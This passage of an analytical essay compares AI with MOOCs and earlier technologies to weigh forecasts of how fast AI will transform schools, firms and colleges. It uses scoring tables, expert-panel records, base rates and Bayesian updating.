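Another difference is that MOOCs cost learners more over time, whereas AI is getting cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $100 today would cost about $8 next year and 60 cents the year after. Some prices fell much faster. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in under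 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

Lower prices increase adoption only where price was the obstacle. The Tennessee students didn't use Khanmigo even though it was free to them, and the University of California's faculty objected for reasons other than the price of $2 per person. A 13-fold fall in price matters much more to a company that wants software to answer a million customer emails.

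### The list of features, use by use

AI is too broad for a single score on the earlier list of features, so the next table gives separate scores for six uses. The scores are again judgements, made by the same method as for the historical cases.

| Use of AI | Usable without consent? | Free of incumbents' licences? | Little effort for users? | Replaces the paid part? | Improved fast? | Score | Position in December 2026 |
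|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor in school lessons | No | No | No | No | Partly | 0.5 | Students use it little |
| Substitute for a degree | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | 1 | No sign of it |
| Reading medical scans | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | 2.5 | Absorbed so far |
| Office work inside a firm | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | 4 | Wide use, few hours |
| Homework answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 | Transformative for Chegg |
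| Freelance projects done on a computer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 | Too early to judge |

If "partly" counts as yes, the rule about consent and payment predicts that AI will at least partly transform office work, homework help and freelance work, and that schools, universities and hospitals will absorb it. It predicts this for hospitals because they choose their own software and a licensed doctor must answer for the diagnosis. That would help explain why Hinton was wrong about radiologists even though software for reading scans improved.

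Chegg's fall is only weak support for the rule, because the outcome was known before anyone scored the case. Freelance work is a fairer test. If the best score on the Remote Labor Index passes 80 per cent by the end of 2027, but clients in 2029 still spend as much on freelance programmers, designers and writers as they did in 2025, after inflation, the rule will have failed in a case where its prediction was strongest.

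Office work is the hardest case to judge. Employees can start using a chatbot on their own, but they keep any time it saves until their employer changes how many people it hires or what they do. So the answer on payment is "partly" for now. It could become "yes" if firms began to buy finished work from AI agents instead of giving their staff better tools.

### Will schools tame AI?

Justin Reich, who led much of the research on MOOC completion, holds that schools tame every new technology by fitting it into what they already do. His record on MOOCs is good. *Sifting through detritus*, a newsletter from CRPE, a research centre on public education, quotes his 2013 prediction that most MOOCs would become "talking textbooks with auto-graded worksheets", useful to some people in some circumstances. The newsletter predicts a similar outcome for AI tutors.

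Rowe, in *Generative AI and the hype cycle*, asks whether universities will domesticate generative AI as they did MOOCs, or whether it is fundamentally different. The Tennessee trial, the bans and the university contracts favour Reich's answer, that they will domesticate it. Homework fits this answer less well, because chatbots arrived there without any school choosing them, and teachers have had to respond. But the response at Brown was a supervised exam, which is older than any of the technologies Reich studied, and the professor kept control of the marks.

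A change in who teaches would count against Reich, but wide use of AI in schools would not, since schools can fit a technology that everybody uses into their existing routines. Reich will have been wrong about AI if, by autumn 2031, one American public school pupil in twenty gets most lessons in a core subject from software while an adult in the room supervises but does not teach. He would also be wrong about universities if several large employers accepted an AI-run test in place of a bachelor's degree.

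### Will AI spread as slowly as electricity did?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the building of useful products, and both from the slow changes that people and organisations make before they benefit. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They expect AI's economic effects to unfold over decades, because firms have to reorganise and mistakes can have serious consequences in fields such as medicine.

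The history of the electric motor supports their view, and so does the fact that people use generative AI for only about 5 per cent of their working hours. The view also explains how the best score on a benchmark can rise 16-fold in 13 months while most firms report no change in headcount. Chegg fits less well, because its customers did not have to reorganise anything and the change took a few years rather than decades. The argument is therefore strongest for large organisations and weaker where individual customers can leave.

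Productivity figures could refute Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but high benchmark scores could not, because the view already allows for rapid gains in ability. American output per hour has grown by about 2 per cent a year over the long run. If it averaged 4 per cent or more from 2027 to 2031, AI would be spreading through the economy much faster than they expect, or raising productivity far more than they expect with little reorganisation by firms. Slow growth over the same years would support their view only modestly, since it could also mean that AI is not very useful.

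### Will AI research outrun these limits?

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks earlier technologies are a poor guide because none of them could improve itself. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all contributors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

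The list of features partly supports this view. An AI company needs no licence or outside consent to use AI in its own research. The work is done on computers and is expensive, and the company has strong reason to reorganise around a better tool. If AI can transform any institutions quickly, they will probably be the companies that make it.

Whether the effects would then spread quickly is a separate question. In the scenario, highly capable systems design robots and factories, which are built in special zones with fewer rules, so nobody has to wait for existing firms to adapt. But a factory still needs land, power, machines and a government willing to relax its rules. Even an AI that had surpassed every researcher would need a school district's permission to teach the district's pupils.

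The forecast about ability is easy to test, apart from its exception for a substantial slowdown. If the leading AI companies still rely on people to choose and direct most of their research at the end of 2028, the forecast will have been wrong by at least a year. Someone should define a substantial slowdown before then, or almost any delay could be used to excuse a missed forecast.

The claim that AI would advance faster than institutions could absorb it needs a separate test, which can begin only if the first forecast comes true. If one company has AI researchers better than any person, and three years later output per hour outside the AI industry is growing no faster than it did in 2026, that would mean AI had transformed the companies that make it while everyone else was still absorbing it.

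## How much should one failed wave of forecasts change a forecast about AI?

One failed wave of forecasts should change a forecast about AI only a little. A forecaster who gave AI a 5 per cent chance of closing a quarter of American colleges by 2036 should drop to about 4 per cent on learning that MOOCs did not close that many. Forecasters have also underestimated AI. In 2025 a panel of experts gave AI a 10 per cent chance of helping to solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics by the end of 2027. By November 2026 it had helped to solve two such problems.

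### What one case can show

Laplace's rule of succession, a formula from probability theory, gives a rough idea of how much one failure should count. If all someone knows about a kind of forecast is that s out of n past cases came true, the rule puts the chance that the next one will come true at (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no past cases, the chance is one half, and a single failure lowers it to one third. But for someone who already knew of 20 similar forecasts, four of which came true, one more failure lowers it only from 5/22 to 5/23, or from about 23 to 22 per cent. The failure of the MOOC forecasts should therefore change the expectations of people who know of no similar case, but hardly change anyone else's.

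Even that gives the MOOC failure too much weight, because the rule assumes that cases are picked at random. People remember MOOCs because the promises were heavily publicized and the failure was obvious. Hardly anyone quotes the respondents to the Pew survey who expected universities in 2020 to look much as they had in 2011, though the pandemic proved them wrong too. A list of forecasts drawn from memory will therefore include too many spectacular failures.

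The choice of reference class affects the forecast more than the MOOC case itself does. Of the eight innovations scored earlier, three at least partly transformed an established institution: one of the six from education and both of the others. Among the examples in Christensen's books, the base rate is 62 per cent, counting any substantial loss of market share by the established companies. Choosing which of these classes AI belongs to requires an argument about how AI works, and the forecast then depends mostly on that argument.

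Hindsight also makes the failure look easier to predict than it was. In 2012 the chief academic officers in the Babson survey, who were well placed to judge, were almost evenly split on whether MOOCs could last. A year later the completion figures were public, but a writer on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, still worried that Clay Shirky might be right to call MOOCs a lightning strike on a rotten tree. The writer had spent 20 years in traditional higher education. When a reader objected that MOOCs carried no credit, he replied that this could easily change.

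### How good are forecasters in general?

Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts on politics and economics from 284 experts and compared them with what happened. On average, the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. Those who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, and the best-known experts were, if anything, less accurate. Reporters in 2012 preferred people with one big idea, which may be partly why the famous MOOC forecasts did so badly.

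Tetlock's later tournaments did find some reliably good forecasters, the "superforecasters". In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts on 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease, and 38 of those questions have now been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were almost equally accurate and that both easily beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of the group's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical member's, but it did not beat the trend rule either.

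The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. They would do badly at predicting a sudden change. Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with people's views on the risks of this century, so it doesn't help us decide whose long-term forecasts to trust.

Long-range forecasts of technology have a mixed record. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Reviewers later judged that fewer than half had arrived on time, but that about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications had. Forecasters can therefore be too optimistic about technology in general but roughly right about computers.

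A popular shortcut is the "hype cycle" from Gartner, a technology research firm. It is a curve on which a new technology climbs to a peak of inflated expectations, drops into a trough of disillusionment and then rises slowly to a plateau of productive use. In 2013 Jonathan Tapson, an acting dean at the University of Western Sydney, applied the curve to MOOCs. According to The Scholarly Kitchen, he expected "a very slow tsunami" that would take 10 or 20 years. He allowed that MOOCs might fall into the trough and stay there, but he also thought the change would be "imperceptible while it happens", so nothing observed before 2033 could count against his forecast.

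The hype cycle is hard to test because its vertical axis has no unit. Press enthusiasm for MOOCs peaked in 2012, new learners at Harvard and MIT peaked in 2015–16, and Coursera's shares peaked in the spring of 2021, so a believer can pick whichever peak fits. In 2024 *The Economist* traced breakthrough technologies over time and estimated that only about a fifth went through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fell into the trough never came out. The cycle is therefore a weak argument that AI must crash after a peak or recover after a crash.

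### Where forecasters were too cautious

The clearest errors in the 2022 study concerned AI. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

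The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) then asked its experts a much harder question, in August and September 2025, about the seven "Millennium Prize Problems". The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each in 2000, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10 per cent chance of solving or substantially helping to solve another by 2027, a 20 per cent chance by 2030 and a 60 per cent chance by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 50 per cent or more and another quarter put it at 10 per cent or less.

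Optimists on the panel cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was within "a year or year and a half" of solving one of the problems. Pessimists cited the Clay Institute's president, who thought AI was "very far away". Many pessimists also argued from the base rate of one solution in 25 years, and some thought AI would need an entirely new design.

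On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and proved that the flow can "blow up", meaning that part of the fluid moves infinitely fast. The agents built on a strategy that two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed over several years. Hassabis had been nearly right about the date, though a rival company solved the problem.

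The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread among the other numbers, followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI model Claude. The Korea Daily's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says he released a four-page announcement and about 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. An MIT mathematician confirmed the result the next day with a separate checker. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that the Lean community then declared its "full confidence" in the proof.

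One solution in 25 years is a rate of 0.04 a year. If solutions arrived at random at that rate, the chance of two or more in a given year would be about 0.04²/2, or 0.0008. The pessimists had correctly counted how often people solve such problems, but that reference class stopped being useful once something other than people began working on them. Base rates worked well for Finkelstein on videocassettes and fairly well for Kelchen on small colleges because students and colleges went on behaving much as before.

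The Riemann hypothesis also shows how little one failure can mean when a technology is improving. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (10 August 2026) reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove it, but had made progress on a related question. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a proof than a week earlier. That was a reasonable account of the August result, but the proof came 102 days later. MOOCs differ because their completion rates did not improve.

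The panel's miss deserves the same caution as the MOOC promoters' miss. Events to which people give a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten. Two surprises in the same direction, the Olympiad and the Millennium problems, are better evidence of a bias, although the same burst of progress caused both. Other forecasts point the same way. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy and colleagues (2025) report that only 23 per cent of the panel's experts expected AI to score above 90 per cent by 2030 on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a test made of research-style problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a harder fourth tier, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

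By spring 2026, before AI solved either Millennium problem, the experts had modestly raised their expectations. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers the same people gave nine months apart. They rated how important AI will be to society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an eight. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

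### Ability and adoption

The panel's question about the Millennium problems is still officially open. The answer depends on whether the Clay Institute credibly reports a solution and, if people did part of the work, on whether most of a panel of five mathematicians agree that AI's part was original, important and probably indispensable. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the institute wants mathematicians to understand the proof and broadly accept it before it pays. Alpöge himself admits that he has barely begun to understand the whole proof. Most newspapers did not wait for that acceptance, and Euronews' headline, *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026), is typical.

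Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on the panel, anticipated this. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that he gave 2 per cent for 2027 but 40 per cent for 2030 because the Clay Institute's rules require two years between publication and a prize. Even if a journal had published the Riemann proof on the day Alpöge announced it, the two years would run until November 2028. But the question does not mention the prize, so a lenient judge could say "yes" sooner.

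Someone who thought AI was decades away from such a proof could have answered 2 per cent, and so could someone who expected one within a year but knew the rule. The forecast combined what AI can do with how fast an institution will certify it, and MOOC forecasts had likewise combined capability with certification. Separating the two is tedious, but otherwise nobody can tell which part of a forecast failed.

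Mayland compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because its abilities grow quickly but come into use slowly. His example is driverless taxis, which supplied 0.27 per cent of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. He assumed the share would double every year, which gives 2.2 per cent in 2027 and 17.3 per cent in 2030. The expert panel's median forecast for 2027 was 7.3 per cent. Mayland thinks the experts gave too little weight to regulators and to the work of launching in one city after another.

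The battery is a good comparison, but the record is less tidy, as the next table shows. The figures for firms come from the Census Bureau's survey of their own expectations. The revenue row comes from AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which looks back at forecasts made for 2025.

| Forecast | Kind | What forecasters expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold for AI by 2025 | Ability | 2.3% and 8.6% chance | Happened in July 2025 |
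| AI helps solve a Millennium problem by 2027 | Ability, plus certification | 10% chance | Two solved by November 2026, none certified |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Ability | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 | Deployment | 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power in 2024 | Price | $4.50 and $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
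| AI companies' revenue in 2025 | Adoption | Lower than the outcome | Grew faster than expected |
| Share of American firms using AI, November 2026 | Adoption | 23% at most | About 25% |

In rows with two expectations, the first comes from superforecasters and the second from subject experts. Forecasters were too cautious about both mathematical milestones, and by May AI could already handle software tasks nearly as long as they expected by the end of the year. They were far too optimistic about machines that companies had to build and pay for. The recent errors in forecasts of AI adoption have been underestimates. Forecasts about software that people can start using at once evidently err more like the mathematics forecasts than the carbon capture ones.

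Even with a perfect forecast of AI's abilities, its effect on jobs would be uncertain. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that standard economic models give no clear prediction for short-run employment, partly because automating some tasks makes other tasks more valuable.

### Will AI close a quarter of American colleges by 2036?

This claim is vague in the same way as the old forecasts about MOOCs. It needs definitions of "AI", "close" and "colleges", and a probability instead of "will". One more precise version is that by 31 December 2036, at least 25 per cent of the degree-granting institutions that NCES listed for 2025–26 will have closed or merged into another institution, and most of a panel of five higher-education economists will agree that so many would not have closed or merged without AI. The panel is a weakness because the economists may disagree, but the forecast needs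 their judgement because nobody can observe a world without AI. The federal closure table now stops at 2022–23, and with a similar delay the result would not appear until about 2040.

About 4,000 colleges were left in 2023 after the closures counted earlier, ignoring new ones. Recently, about 33 have closed and 10 have merged each year, which is roughly 1.1 per cent of the total. If that rate continues, 10 per cent will disappear over ten years (1 − 0.989^10). Losing a quarter would take 2.8 per cent a year, because 0.972^10 is about 0.75, so AI would have to cause the loss of nearly 600 colleges that would otherwise have survived.

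The next step is to split the claim into stages, each with a test of its own:

1. **Students use AI.** In 2028, at least half of American undergraduates use it for their studies every week.
2. **Employers accept other proof of skill.** By 2031, a fifth of the job advertisements that would once have demanded a degree accept an AI-run test or a similar credential instead.
3. **Enrolment falls.** In autumn 2034, American colleges have fewer than 14.7 million students, a quarter below the 19.6 million of 2024.
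4. **Colleges fail.** A quarter of them close or merge by the end of 2036, and the panel attributes it to AI.

The probabilities in the next table are guesses chosen to show the method, and each assumes that the earlier stages have happened. The first stage is nearly certain, since more than half of middle and high school students said in 2025 that they used AI for school. The forecast depends most on the second stage. Employers have had 14 years to accept MOOC certificates in place of degrees and mostly haven't. At the third stage, some students would still enrol for the company, sports or laboratories. At the fourth, colleges can shrink without closing, as Horn found when they cut whole departments.

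| | Cautious forecaster | Middle forecaster | Bold forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Students use AI | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 2. Employers accept other proof | 5% | 15% | 50% |
| 3. Enrolment falls by a quarter | 15% | 25% | 50% |
| 4. A quarter of colleges fail | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| All four (multiplied) | 0.2% | 1.8% | 17% |
| AI does it some other way | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Total | about 1% | about 5% | about 27% |

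The row for other ways matters because multiplying the probabilities of a long chain of stages can make almost anything look impossible. AI might remove so many graduate jobs that degrees stop paying off, even if employers accept no substitute. Cheating might destroy trust in grades. A forecaster who leaves out such routes will be too confident that nothing will happen. In the middle column, these routes contribute more to the total than the chain does.

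The bold forecaster's total is more than 20 times the cautious one's. They disagree mostly about employers, enrolment and closures, and not at all about whether students will use AI, so news that 90 per cent of students now use a chatbot should barely change either forecast.

### Updating on MOOCs

Under Bayes' rule, how much evidence should change a probability depends on the ratio between how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and how likely it would be if the claim were false. Evidence that is about equally likely either way should barely change the probability.

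The middle forecaster's 5 per cent means that AI closes a quarter of American colleges by 2036 in 50 of 1,000 possible histories. We know that MOOCs did not close a quarter of colleges first, so we can cross out every history in which they did. Suppose that MOOCs fall short in 80 per cent of the 50, since a college system fragile enough to lose to AI might well have survived recorded lectures, and in 95 per cent of the other 950. That leaves 40 histories in which AI closes a quarter of colleges and about 903 in which it does not. The forecast falls to 40 in 943, or 4.2 per cent.

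The calculation is shorter with odds. The prior odds were 50 to 950, or 0.053, and the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.95, or 0.84. Multiplying them gives odds of 0.044, which is again a probability of 4.2 per cent.

The 80 per cent is also a guess, and it depends on how similar MOOCs and AI are. If they were very similar, MOOCs would probably have closed colleges in any world where AI will, and the figure might be 30 per cent. If they had nothing in common, the two figures would be equal and the failure of MOOCs would not change the forecast. The next table applies each view to the three totals.

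| View of MOOCs and AI | Ratio | Cautious: 1% becomes | Middle: 5% becomes | Bold: 27% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in common | 1 | 1% | 5% | 27% |
| Loosely alike | 0.84 | 0.8% | 4.2% | 24% |
| Near-twins | 0.32 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 10% |

The loose view seems the most reasonable, since AI has improved much faster than MOOCs did but still cannot award a degree. On that view, the failure of MOOCs lowers the total by 0.8 points, while doubling the middle forecaster's guess about employers, from 15 to 30 per cent, raises it by 1.8 points.

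Success would have been much stronger evidence than failure was. If MOOCs had closed a quarter of the colleges, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.20/0.05, or 4, and the middle forecaster should have moved from 5 to 17 per cent. When most forecasts of revolution fail, one more failure often adds little information.

School radio, television and teaching machines failed for many of the same reasons as MOOCs, so adding them to the evidence changes the forecast less than four independent failures would. Four independent cases with a likelihood ratio of 0.84 each would roughly halve the 5 per cent, to 2.6 per cent.

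The 15 per cent for employers already draws on the record of MOOC certificates, so a forecaster who then applies Bayes' rule to the total counts the same failure twice. It is probably cleaner to use the MOOC record only at the second stage, where it bears most directly. Someone who would have said 30 per cent before hearing of MOOCs, and who thinks the record is 0.4 times as likely if employers are going to change their minds as if they are not, ends up at about 15 per cent. The total then falls from 6.6 to 4.8 per cent, and the MOOC record justifies no further reduction.

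Mayland finishes his forecasts with a pre-mortem, in which he imagines that he was wrong and asks why. If AI does close a quarter of the colleges, the middle forecaster's most likely mistake will have been using a rate from a period when the cause was absent, as the pessimists did with the Millennium problems. The second stage would give the first warning. If a fifth of those job advertisements accept another credential by 2031, the chance will be 12.5 per cent based on the remaining two stages alone, and the forecaster should say so that year instead of waiting for 2036.
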